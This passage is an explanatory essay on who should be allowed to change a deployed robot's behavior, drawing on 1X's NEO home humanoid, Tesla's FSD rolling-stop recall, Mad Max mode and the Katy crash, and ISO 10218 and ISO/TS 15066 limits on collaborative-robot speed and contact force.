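# How far end users should be allowed to reshape a deployed robot's behavior

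## Who can change a robot's behavior, and in what ways

End-user modification of a robot means changing how it behaves after its manufacturer has sold it. A person may do this by moving a slider in an app, telling the robot what to do, training it on a new chore or replacing its software. Factories have long needed such changes because the same arm may weld in one plant and pack boxes in another. Engineers usually make the changes there, but companies are now beginning to offer general-purpose robots to households and care homes, where the person changing the robot may have no training. Engineers, manufacturers, consumer advocates and lawmakers disagree about how much that person should be free to change.

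NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, shows how one company has divided control of its robot. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that the robotics company 1X would sell NEO for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month, with first deliveries in 2026. In early November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still called NEO "upcoming", though 1X's chief executive had promised that robots would reach homes by the end of the year. Most of what outsiders know about its controls therefore comes from 1X's pages and press demonstrations.

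### What 1X fixes and what the owner sets

Some limits come from 1X. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told The Wall Street Journal that NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. "Can't" could cover several mechanisms. The weight limit depends partly on the motors, and the specifications on 1X's product page, *NEO*, list an arm payload of 18 pounds, a carrying limit of 55 and a lifting limit of 154. The specifications give no figure for heat or sharpness, and a hand that can hold a spoon can also hold a paring knife. A ban on knives must therefore come from something else, perhaps the robot's training, a program that recognizes blades and stops the hand, or a rule for the people who direct it. The difference matters because an owner might get around some of these, but not others,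 with a well-phrased request.

Other limits are set in writing. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to "personal, domestic use only" and forbid resale. 1X also tells customers to use NEO "only as intended" and to stay attentive while it works, especially near children, vulnerable people or pets, in an FAQ quoted in TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. TechRadar's writer noted that this advice fits poorly with the launch video, in which the owner leaves the house while the robot cleans.

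The owner's controls mostly concern time, place and access. The owner lists and schedules chores by app or by voice. If NEO does not know a chore, the owner can book a session with a 1X Expert, an employee who controls the robot remotely through a virtual-reality headset. These sessions also produce examples for the robot to learn from. PC Gamer's *I have no mouth, and I must clean* reports that no employee can take control without the owner's approval, and that 1X can blur the residents in the video. According to The Jerusalem Post, the owner's app also sets which tasks the remote employee will perform. Børnich treats data as a similar choice, in which the owner gets a more useful robot by accepting more intrusion. However, he also told the Journal that anyone buying in 2026 is accepting a "social contract" under which 1X gets data.

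Owners can also mark no-go zones, but accounts differ on what these zones do. PC Gamer describes zones that the software blocks NEO from entering. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes zones, such as bedrooms and bathrooms, that NEO may not enter under remote control. If Ynetnews is right, marking a nursery as a no-go zone would stop a remote operator from looking around in it, but the robot might still enter when working by itself.

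### Four parties, and people who are several of them at once

The maker is the company that designs the robot and places it on the market. The operator is the business or institution that installs and runs it, such as a factory, a restaurant or a care home. The end user is the person who lives or works with the robot and directs it day to day. A bystander is anyone the robot can affect who did not choose its settings: a courier at the door, a toddler, the patient in the next bed. (Journalists often call the 1X employee in the headset an "operator" too. "Remote pilot" is a safer name, because that person neither installed the robot nor runs the household.)

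One person can fill several of these roles. When a family buys a NEO directly from 1X, no other business acts as operator, so the buyer decides where the robot may go and at what hours. The same buyer is an end user when asking the robot to do the laundry, and a bystander when a teenage son has set its schedule without telling anyone. The robot's owner and its user can also be different parties. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* explains that subscribers either extend their plan or return the robot, so 1X is both the maker and the owner of a machine in someone else's home. During an Expert session, a 1X employee also takes over directing the robot.

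Outside the home, more people are involved with a robot. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X's NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) urges 1X to offer humanoids that remote workers control, with fleets stationed in homes, hotels and eldercare facilities. In the eldercare version, the facility would be the operator, a resident the end user and the resident's roommate a bystander. The remote pilot might work for the maker, the facility or a staffing agency. A rule that "the user may change the settings" would be of little help there unless it specified which of these people counted as the user.

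### Five kinds of change

Changes to a robot differ in how much of its behavior they can affect and how much of the result the maker could have tested beforehand.

Choosing a setting changes a robot's behavior the least. The user picks from options the maker has prepared, such as closing a room to the robot or having it start vacuuming at ten. 1X can check that the robot stays out of a closed room, even though it cannot test every floor plan.

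Giving an instruction or a preference goes further, because nobody can list in advance everything a person might say. 1X gives the example of an instruction to "Get the door". A preference is a lasting instruction, such as keeping the wine glasses on the upper shelf or doing nothing noisy during the baby's nap. 1X has since said, in a press release about the model that drives NEO, that the robot can generate and execute actions across countless scenarios. The truer that is, the smaller the share of possible requests 1X can have tested.

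Teaching a robot a task adds a new behavior. With NEO, the owner chooses the task and a 1X employee teaches it in an Expert session. Owners can also pilot the robot themselves by phone or headset, but the product page describes this as remote control and links learning to the Expert. Other designs let end users do the teaching. For example, a factory worker can guide a robot arm by hand through the motions of packing a carton and save the result. Whoever teaches the robot can also pass on bad habits, such as always reaching across the stove.

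A user can also install a skill made by others. The closest example in the NEO announcement is the software update, which Jang and colleagues write will give the robot new abilities over time, but those updates come from the robot's maker. A skill from another company is a harder case. For example, a household might download a dishwasher-loading skill that its developer tried only on a different robot, with plastic plates. The household did not write the skill and cannot read it, and the robot's maker may never have seen it.

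Replacing software or hardware can change a robot's behavior the most. An owner might load a different control program or bolt on a longer gripper. 1X's staff have done something similar with spare parts. Koetsier describes a video in which a detached NEO head, a factory reject, finds and plays a film on the television when someone asks it to pick one. Other staff have used such heads to run their whole houses. Unlike the other changes, replacement can remove the component that enforced a limit.

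The extent of a change to a robot is a poor guide to its danger. Raising the robot's top speed may take one tap on a settings screen, yet be more dangerous than replacing its entire voice system.

### Why movement makes the difference

The head above the books has the cameras, microphones and computing of a home robot but no arms or legs. If it mishears a request, it plays the wrong film and someone picks another. If a complete NEO mishears a request, it moves its 66-pound body to carry out the wrong task.

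1X gives its robot's walking speed as 1.4 meters per second and its maximum running speed as 6.2. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, a user who could raise the speed limit from the first figure to the second could increase the robot's energy nearly twentyfold, from about 29 joules to about 575. The company has built much of the protection into the robot's body, with soft polymer padding, covered joints that cannot pinch, and light, low-inertia drives. It also lists a value below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a crash-test measure of how violently a blow accelerates a head. A user can't remove the padding with a spoken request, but the padding doesn't soften objects the robot holds, such as a cast-iron pan. The product page gives the hands a top speed of 8 meters per second.

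A robot's physical mistakes also can't be undone. An app's maker can withdraw a bad update overnight, and most users will have lost only some time, but withdrawing a robot's update won't heal an injured wrist. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, says NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control but that reliable autonomy is still missing, and worries about crushed glassware. Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, notes that NEO sometimes falls over.

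A robot's settings affect everyone within reach of its arms, including guests who don't know the settings exist. Someone who adjusts a phone mostly takes on the risk himself, apart from the risk to his contacts' privacy. This difference is the main reason that owning a robot gives someone a weaker claim to change its behavior than owning a phone does, and it matters more in a care home corridor than in the flat of someone who lives alone.

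### The safety envelope

Engineers usually separate a robot's instructions from its safety envelope, the limits on force, speed, space and action that it must not exceed whatever its instructions. In industry, these limits are based on a documented risk assessment for the particular robot, task and place. NEO's ban on hot and sharp objects would be part of the envelope if no request could override it, and so would a no-go zone if it actually keeps the robot out.

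Tightening a setting reduces what the robot may do, for example by barring it from a room, and loosening a setting lets it do more. Letting anyone tighten settings but only experts loosen them is a sensible first rule, but it has exceptions because tightening can also cause harm. A robot whose grip limit is too low will drop the glass that the limit was meant to protect, and one barred from the bathroom cannot bring a phone to a person who has fallen there.

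The envelope is harder to build for new robots because of how they produce their movements. In a conventionally programmed arm, an engineer can find and read the line of code that sets the speed. NEO runs on a model called Redwood, which 1X describes, in a passage quoted by TechRadar, as a transformer that handles whole tasks "end-to-end", such as fetching objects and opening doors. A model of this kind is a learned policy, which turns camera images and instructions into movement using a very large number of trained numerical values. It contains no readable rules, so an engineer can't inspect or lock a line about knives. If new lessons adjust the same values that produce the old chores, teaching the robot to fold towels could also slightly change how it hands over a cup. The maker can try to train a limit into the policy, or can add a runtime filter, which is separate software that checks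 each intended movement and blocks the ones that would break a limit.

Such a filter can check a robot's speed more easily than it can recognize semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what an object is and who is receiving it. For example, a robot could hand bleach to a child slowly and with a gentle grip. Børnich's ban on hot and sharp things is an attempt to prevent some of these hazards by excluding whole categories of objects.

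### The question and four answers to it

Each of the five kinds of change requires deciding who may make it, within what bounds, and who enforces those bounds. NEO's Expert sessions show why enforcement has to be decided separately. The owner appears to control the first two, since a session needs the owner's approval and the owner can limit its hours and tasks. But the approval runs through 1X's app and software, so the company enforces a restriction on its own employees. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports the approval rule as a claim by 1X. Børnich concedes, according to The Jerusalem Post, that a security breach is always possible, and an intruder would not seek the owner's approval.

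Suppose an owner with arthritis wants a home robot to slice bread, but the maker has ruled out knives. Four positions differ on whether the owner should be allowed to change that rule.

- The maker decides: the company that designed and tested the robot should fix its behavior, and if it has ruled out knives the owner must buy sliced bread.
- Users adjust within certified limits: the owner may switch on slicing if someone competent has tested it and shown that the robot stays inside its safety envelope while doing it.
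- Users and owners decide: the robot and the kitchen belong to the owner, who may accept the risk and, if need be, install software that allows the knife.
- Public rules decide: legislators and regulators should settle which robots may handle blades near people, because neither the maker nor the owner speaks for the visitor at the table.

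## The case for fixing behavior at the factory

The case for leaving a robot's behavior to its maker rests on testing and doesn't assume that owners are careless. The company has tested the robot in one form, and an owner who changes its behavior gets a robot that nobody has tested. Home robots are too new to show how well this argument holds up, so the best evidence comes from cars. Tesla has sold driving software with selectable behavior for years, and US regulators have recorded much of what happened.

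### Why an untested setting is a risk

A safety claim covers only the behavior that someone tested. A maker that operates a robot at walking pace for 10,000 hours without an injury has learned little about how safe the same robot is at running speed.

Tesla's statistics show how easily this point gets lost. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver watches and stays ready to take over. In Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard that makes the company's case for European approval, Tesla reports that cars under FSD had major collisions at rates 40 to 69 percent lower, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove themselves with active safety features. Tesla breaks these rates down by road, type of control and period, but not by speed profile, the setting that determines how assertively the car drives. Suppose drivers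 covered a twentieth of their miles in a profile that doubled the crash rate. The overall rate would rise by only 5 percent, and the software would still look much safer than a human driver. (Tesla also cautions that drivers choose when to switch FSD on, so the comparison can't prove that the software caused the difference.)

Each added setting also multiplies the number of configurations to test. A robot with 12 settings and four values for each has 4¹², or about 16.8 million, configurations. Testing each one for a minute would take almost 32 years, and a thirteenth setting would quadruple that. To keep the work manageable, a test team would test every pair of values together at least once, which takes a few dozen runs, and skip combinations of settings that can't affect each other, such as the language of the voice and the strength of the grip. But this can miss hazards that need three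 settings at once. A robot that moves fast, passes close to people and makes no sound might startle someone on the stairs, even if any two of those settings together would be tolerable. A learned policy also makes it harder to predict which settings interact.

Users are badly placed to discover such a problem. If a setting makes a robot drop what it is carrying once in every 10,000 chores, a household that gives the robot five chores a day has about an 83 percent chance of seeing no drop in the first year. A household that sees none will reasonably conclude that the setting is fine. Across 50,000 such households, the robots would drop things about 9,100 times a year.

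Something similar seems to have happened at an intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD on October 7, 2025. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) describes six reports of crashes after a Tesla under FSD had entered an intersection against a red light. Several incidents had occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, which suggested to the agency that the problem might be repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action there. A driver who had passed hundreds of other traffic lights without trouble would have had no reason to expect the problem, and the pattern became visible only when someone collected the reports.

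Bystanders haven't consented to the robot's behavior, whether the maker or the owner chose it. Their lack of consent doesn't by itself favor the maker, but it does mean that the owner's consent can't settle the matter. If neither party can speak for bystanders, there is a good case for deferring to the one with better evidence about the risk, which is usually the maker after thorough testing.

### The rolling stop

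Tesla once let drivers choose to have their cars roll through stop signs. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, which Tesla filed with NHTSA on January 27, 2022, the company introduced the "rolling stop" on October 20, 2020, in a software update for a limited group of drivers who were trying the beta version of FSD.

A car would roll through an intersection without coming to a complete stop only if seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, at less than 5.6 mph, and every road entering the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the car had to detect no relevant moving cars and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

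The design was fairly cautious. A speed of 5.6 mph is a slow jog, many human drivers roll through stop signs, and these drivers had asked for the function. But the conditions weren't equally reliable, because software can enforce a maximum speed quite precisely but can only wait for pedestrians the car detects.

Tesla knew of no crash, injury or warranty claim connected with the rolling stop. It met with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, to discuss the function, and on January 20 it decided to issue a recall, which it describes as voluntary. An over-the-air update due in early February would disable the function. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, later releases of FSD Beta would leave it out too.

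Tesla's entries on the form show how little the driver's choice mattered. The company counted 53,822 affected cars by checking which had received the software, whether or not the driver had turned the function on, and it estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect. It therefore treated the option itself as the defect. Tesla could have added a warning, lowered the ceiling or asked drivers to confirm their choice, but it removed the function for everyone, despite the drivers' opt-in and the clean record. The stated risk was that entering the intersection without a complete stop "may increase the risk of collision."

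The recall is weaker evidence for the rest of the case. Tesla deliberately designed the function, set its conditions and released it, so nobody had stumbled on a dangerous combination of settings. Traffic law also gave the regulator a clear standard, since it requires drivers to stop at stop signs. There is no equivalent rule for how close a home robot may pass to a sleeping dog, so a regulator would find it harder to show that a home robot's setting was a defect.

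### Mad Max and the responsible driver

In October 2025 Tesla gave drivers a more aggressive speed profile called Mad Max. Its release note, quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025), described "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* notes that Tesla first used the name in 2018, before FSD was available, and that reports soon followed of cars speeding and rolling through stop signs in the revived mode. Reuters journalist Shepardson reported that Tesla had reposted a social media message recommending the mode to anyone running late.

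NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile and told reporters that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" and for obeying traffic laws.

That statement is consistent with the rolling-stop recall, in which the driver's choice didn't excuse the defect, because a driver's duty to obey the law is separate from a maker's duty to sell a car without defects. When NHTSA opened its wider investigation of FSD that month, it also called the driver fully responsible, then set out to examine whether the software's unexpected maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision." Drivers can hardly supervise a car that gives them no warning before it crosses into oncoming traffic. By contrast, a driver who picks Mad Max, a profile that Tesla describes as faster, can't claim to be surprised by the speed. That driver therefore bears more of the blame, but this doesn't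 make a cyclist in the next lane any safer.

NHTSA does not appear to have ruled on Mad Max since then. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which puts detailed questions to Tesla, cites 80 complaints and reports. The request's definition of the alleged defect mentions traffic signals, wrong-way driving, lane use and railroad crossings, but not speeding or speed profiles. NHTSA (2026) later gave Tesla until April 13, 2026, to supply part of its answers.

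A newer dispute concerns alleged speeding that Tesla could not blame on a driver's choice. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed past schools while driving themselves. The agency began reviewing the petition on October 9, 2026, and has not yet decided whether to grant it. The review covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes.

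In Europe, Tesla has asked for five exemptions from the international rules on driver assistance, which it lists on a dashboard. Under the fifth, FSD could in some cases exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to suit the surrounding traffic. As worded, the exemption leaves this decision to the software and doesn't mention a driver's choice of profile. Tesla supports the request with 708 randomly selected European samples in which the system was already over the limit. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This figure doesn't measure crashes, and where everyone speeds, the Tesla may speed too. The dashboard is also only an application, so it doesn't show which speeds a European authority has allowed.

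### The driver's foot in Katy, Texas

A fixed speed setting does little if the user can override it with a pedal. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the front of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila, who was inside. According to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

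KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026) gives a fuller account of the crash, drawn from the investigators' affidavit. The car had slowed almost to a stop when the driver pressed the accelerator and overrode its default speed. Moments later, as FSD signaled for a turn, he allegedly pressed harder until the pedal reached the floor. Investigators found no braking in the final minute, no stuck pedal and no mechanical fault. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reports that they also found he had searched for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid."

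There are at least three explanations of why he did it. Prosecutors allege recklessness. The driver reportedly told investigators he had passed out, although medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*, a partly opinionated trade blog post, suggests he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal. As of mid-July, he had not entered a plea, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026), and the NTSB had not determined the probable cause of the crash.

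Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) took the preliminary findings to mean the software was probably not at fault. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) is more skeptical of the word "overridden." Trial evidence in Benavides, an earlier case that Tesla lost, showed that pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control in Autopilot, Tesla's older system, but left automatic steering and emergency braking on. The post leaves open whether FSD works the same way. Electrek says it does, with the driver controlling the speed while the software continues to steer. If so, "override" is misleading, because the driver and the software each control part of the car.

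In the terms used for robots, the accelerator is a loosening control, and in Katy it had no effective limit. The driver could go from a neighborhood speed to 73 mph without opening a menu or confirming anything. A speed cap that the pedal couldn't override would have helped whether he was reckless, unconscious or confused. But it would also have created risks, because drivers occasionally need to accelerate out of danger, and a car that misread a highway sign as 30 mph could hold its driver to that speed in fast traffic.

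A home robot seldom needs extra speed to escape danger, so its maker can set stricter limits on overrides. Anyone nearby should be able to make the robot stop, and a person pinned under its arm should be able to make it let go. But I see no good reason to let an override increase speed or force beyond the safety envelope.

The Katy crash also draws attention to a side effect of the rolling-stop recall. Electrek writes that many FSD users now press the accelerator at stop signs because the software's full stops feel slow. It gives no figures, and nobody has shown that the recall contributed to the crash. But drivers who do this bring back the rolling stop without the old function's 5.6 mph cap and pedestrian check, and rely entirely on their own judgment. People who find a limit too strict may look for a way around it, and the maker has tested that workaround even less than the setting it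 removed.

### When the maker chooses badly

Tesla itself wrote both the rolling stop and Mad Max, which makes it hard to treat makers as neutral guardians of safety. It had a commercial reason to please impatient drivers, and it promoted Mad Max after releasing it. A company that alone decides how its robot behaves can choose a setting that sells well or collects more data as easily as one that protects the courier at the door.

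Defenders of the factory position can reply that a maker's mistake is at least easy to find and correct. NHTSA had to meet with only one company about the rolling stop, and one software update could remove it from 53,822 cars. If each owner had written their own version, the regulator would have had to find them all. A maker that fixes a robot's speed at the factory also can't blame the customer for choosing a fast one.

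I think this reply is right about correction, but the rolling stop was available for 15 months before Tesla decided to withdraw it, and only after two meetings with a regulator. The maker's control was useful because someone outside the company could press Tesla to act. Without that pressure, the same control would let a company spread a bad choice to every robot overnight.

A single behavior also suits some people badly. Electrek describes a Tesla profile called Sloth that drives below the speed limit, which may suit a nervous passenger but frustrate a delivery driver. People's needs vary more in a home. A robot that hands over a cup at a comfortable speed for a healthy adult may be too quick for someone with a tremor, and a spoken warning is useless to a deaf resident. The standard behavior may be hazardous for these users, and a maker that tested the robot mainly on healthy adults might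 not find out.

The usual answer is to offer a few complete profiles instead of a dozen separate settings. A maker could build one for a household with small children and another for a frail resident, then test each as a whole. With four profiles, the maker has to test four configurations instead of 16.8 million, and people with different needs still get some choice. This answers much of the objection, although someone who is both frail and deaf may not fit any profile. However, offering profiles does not make the maker's choices any better, as Tesla's Mad Max driving mode, also a ready-made profile, shows.

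## The case for adjustable settings inside certified limits

A short menu of profiles leaves out anyone whose needs the maker didn't foresee. Makers of factory robots have long faced this problem and solve it by leaving the final settings to someone who has seen the workplace. The maker supplies the means of limiting the robot and shows that they work reliably. Supporters of the second position want this arrangement wherever robots work near people. Users could change a great deal about a robot, as long as it stayed inside limits that a competent person had tested.

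### Who decides what in a factory

Suppose a bakery buys a robot arm to stack boxes of cookies beside a worker who seals them. The arm comes with safety functions, the parts of its control system whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lists ten for its arms. Some cap the arm's speed, its momentum or the force it can exert on someone it has trapped. Others keep the tool out of part of the room, or slow the arm so that it can always stop within a set time or distance. Universal Robots provides the functions but leaves their values to be set in the risk assessment.

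An integrator, usually a specialist firm though it can be the bakery itself, then combines the arm with a gripper, a pallet and a program. The integrator checks the task for ways someone could get hurt, then chooses settings to prevent them. If the worker's hands come near the arm but her head never does, the integrator can set a speed that is safe for hands and keep the arm out of the space around her face. The worker programs the rest, such as where the boxes go and how gently the gripper puts them down.

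Someone with first-hand knowledge therefore makes each decision. The arrangement also reduces testing, because the integrator has to test only the one configuration the bakery will use.

Much depends on the integrator's competence. SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022) warns that integrators sometimes overlook what makes a task unsafe, and that the person who programs a robot may lack the experience of the person who works beside it. It recommends testing the robot rigorously and consulting the people who will operate it.

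### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, follows the same division of labor. In February 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first major revision since 2011. Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot alone, which it classes as partly completed machinery. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the "robot application", meaning the robot together with its gripper, workpieces, task program and supporting equipment.

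Nelson Shea (2025) writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the 2011 edition of Part 1 required just a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20. Nelson Shea, who led the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for Universal Robots, expects every manufacturer to have gaps to close.

A safety function must also work reliably. Engineers grade its reliability with a performance level from a to e, where later letters mean a lower chance of dangerous failure. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives some of the default levels in Part 2. An emergency stop needs level c. A protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, needs level d, and so does the function that holds a robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. Designers may choose a different level if they document a fuller risk assessment.

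Level d is a demanding requirement. A maker can satisfy Part 1 with a level d function whose probability of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, *New standards for industrial robots*, 2025). At that rate, a robot running day and night would average one such failure in about 258 years. The speed slider in an ordinary phone app has no comparable failure rating.

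Part 1 sets lower requirements for very weak robots, whose safety functions need only meet level b. In these Class I robots, the moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, the tool can't exceed 250 mm/s and the arm can't push with more than 50 N, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag of flour. Every other robot belongs to Class II. According to Ferraro and colleagues, the class depends on what the hardware can do without any safety function limiting it. An owner therefore can't turn a strong robot into a Class I robot by choosing a low speed, which is sensible, because the owner could raise the speed again the next day.

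The weaker requirement can cause problems when someone later fits a more dangerous tool. Ferraro and colleagues calculate that if a protective stop depends on both the arm and the gripper, and the arm's part reaches level b while the gripper's reaches c, the whole stop reaches b at most. An integrator with a high-risk task must improve the arm's part or add a separate stop outside it.

Both parts of the standard now cover cybersecurity where it affects safety. An intruder who could raise a speed limit over the network would override the limit the integrator had set. The contents of BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, also list a clause on verifying the settings of safety functions. Verification matters because even a reliable speed limiter gives little protection if someone has entered the wrong speed.

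Part 2 absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the specification's contact limits went into the new standard unchanged. They appear in an annex that ISO labels "informative", so they are guidance, not strict requirements.

In Europe, a robot whose maker follows the standard has been presumed since September 7, 2026 to meet the legal safety requirements the standard covers, according to IBF Solutions. American standards bodies have published their own adaptation, R15.06-2025 (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*).

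### Why only an application can be collaborative

Companies sell lightweight robot arms with rounded edges as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO avoids the term throughout the new standard, on the grounds that collaboration depends on the application, not just the robot.

In the bakery, for example, an arm with a padded gripper and a cardboard box might bump the worker harmlessly. If the bakery replaced the gripper with an open blade, the same arm at the same speed could cut her badly. SafeWork NSW also uses the example of a blade, and points out that a drill on the end of an arm may keep spinning after an emergency stop has halted the arm. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* similarly warns that the company's safety system doesn't protect the tool or monitor whether the tool is working.

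A certificate for the arm can't cover a use that nobody has assessed. A user who swaps the tool may leave the certified limits without changing any settings. Part 2's requirements concern the work of integration, so they apply to whoever does it. Nelson Shea says that many companies buy the equipment and put it together themselves, and may think that Part 2 doesn't apply to them.

### How fast may a robot touch someone?

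Where contact is possible, the integrator needs to know the robot's maximum permitted speed at contact. ISO/TS 15066 provides a formula for it, which Zanella and colleagues derive from basic mechanics.

The model treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the mass that a person would feel at the point of contact, and arrives at speed v. The body part has an effective mass m_H and starts at rest. The spring stands for the flesh and has stiffness k. As it compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both are moving at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment. Since total momentum stays the same, the shared speed is

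v* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

By then the energy of motion has fallen by ½μv², where μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part:

μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The spring has stored the missing energy. A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k, so the speed at which the force just reaches its limit satisfies ½μv² = F²/2k. Solving for v gives

v = F / √(μk).

The specification's force limits come largely from tests at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 regions of the body in 100 healthy adults to find the force at which pain began. The limits therefore aim to prevent pain, not only injury. The tests used slow, sustained pressure, and the specification allows twice as much force in a brief bump, except on the head and face.

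*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 values for each part of the body. The chest has a force limit of 140 N, which doubles to 280 N for a bump, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg and the speed limit is 280 / √(8 × 25,000), or about 0.63 m/s. At 20 kg, μ rises to 13.3 kg and the limit drops to about 0.48 m/s. The same calculation for the face and hand gives very different speeds.

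| Body part | Force limit in a bump | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit, 10 kg robot | Speed limit, 20 kg robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.12 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 1.34 m/s |

A heavier tool can lower the safe speed considerably. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus everything it carries. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg gripper has an effective mass of 10 kg. If the bakery fits a bigger gripper that weighs 12 kg with its load, the effective mass doubles to 20 kg. If nobody lowers the old speed setting of 0.63 m/s, the model predicts a force of about 361 N on the worker's chest, above the limit of 280 N.

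The shape of the tool matters too, because a narrow edge concentrates the force. The specification also limits pressure, and Zanella and colleagues note that where pressure is the tighter constraint, the safe speed is proportional to the contact area.

A robot must move even more slowly if it could trap a body part, because the part can't move away. Under the specification, the force limit is no longer doubled in this case. Zanella and colleagues argue that this may understate the risk, and that the calculation should also treat the trapped part as infinitely heavy, so that μ equals the robot's effective mass. This added assumption lowers the permitted speed most for small, light parts of the body. For a hand and a 10 kg robot, removing the doubling alone gives a limit of 0.68 m/s, while also treating the hand as infinitely heavy gives 0.16 m/s.

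### What a single fixed speed would cost

These differences are the best argument for adjustable limits. A maker that had to fix one speed for every workplace would have to assume that the robot might trap someone's face against a wall. Zanella and colleagues put the limit for that case at about 0.10 m/s for the Franka Emika Panda, a widely used research arm. If the integrator can rule out trapping and knows that the arm can reach only the chest, the average limit rises to about 1.5 m/s. This is higher than the chest figures above because the Panda is light and the calculation uses its actual posture and direction of movement. A one-meter movement would take ten seconds at the lower speed and less than one second at the higher.

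A robot too slow to keep up with the oven would also tempt the bakery to get around the speed limit, just as some Tesla drivers are tempted to press the accelerator when their car comes to a full stop. The bakery would be less tempted if the integrator could justify a higher speed.

But the formula isn't accurate enough to replace testing. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested four commercial arms against a device that measures impact force. Treating a trapped hand as immovable, they calculated speed limits between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. Some of the measured forces were still too high, and the highest was 427 N against a limit of 280 N. For the back, the formula would mostly have slowed the robots unnecessarily. The researchers concluded that engineers shouldn't use it to estimate the force of a collision with a trapped hand.

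Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a suitable speed by measurement for one position and one body part. Three contact points and two body parts would take more than five hours, so even a minor change to a workplace could stop production for up to a working day. They think this makes flexible use of such robots uneconomical.

That is a serious problem for the second position, which is meant to let users change things. If each change takes a day, a small business will either make few changes or skip the measurements. As a partial remedy, Kirschner and colleagues suggest detailed maps of the force that a particular robot produces at each speed and position. An integrator could start from the map and confirm the result with a few tests. Makers are well placed to produce these maps, since one set of measurements could serve every customer with the same model.

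### How the lowest limit governs

Robot makers separate the safety settings from the controls that workers use every day. For example, according to Standard Bots' *Safety*, part of the manual for the RO1 arm, anyone changing the arm's safety settings must re-enter its PIN, and the changes take effect only after that person taps "Apply Settings". Users can choose from several presets or switch them off and enter their own values. Outside the locked menu, a worker can slow the whole program with a slider or set a speed for a single movement.

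The RO1 always obeys the lowest of these limits. If the safety settings allow 0.75 m/s and the worker sets one movement to 0.2, the arm moves at 0.2. If the worker asks for 1 m/s, the arm moves at 0.75. In mathematical terms, the robot takes the minimum:

v = min(v_safety, v_program, v_step).

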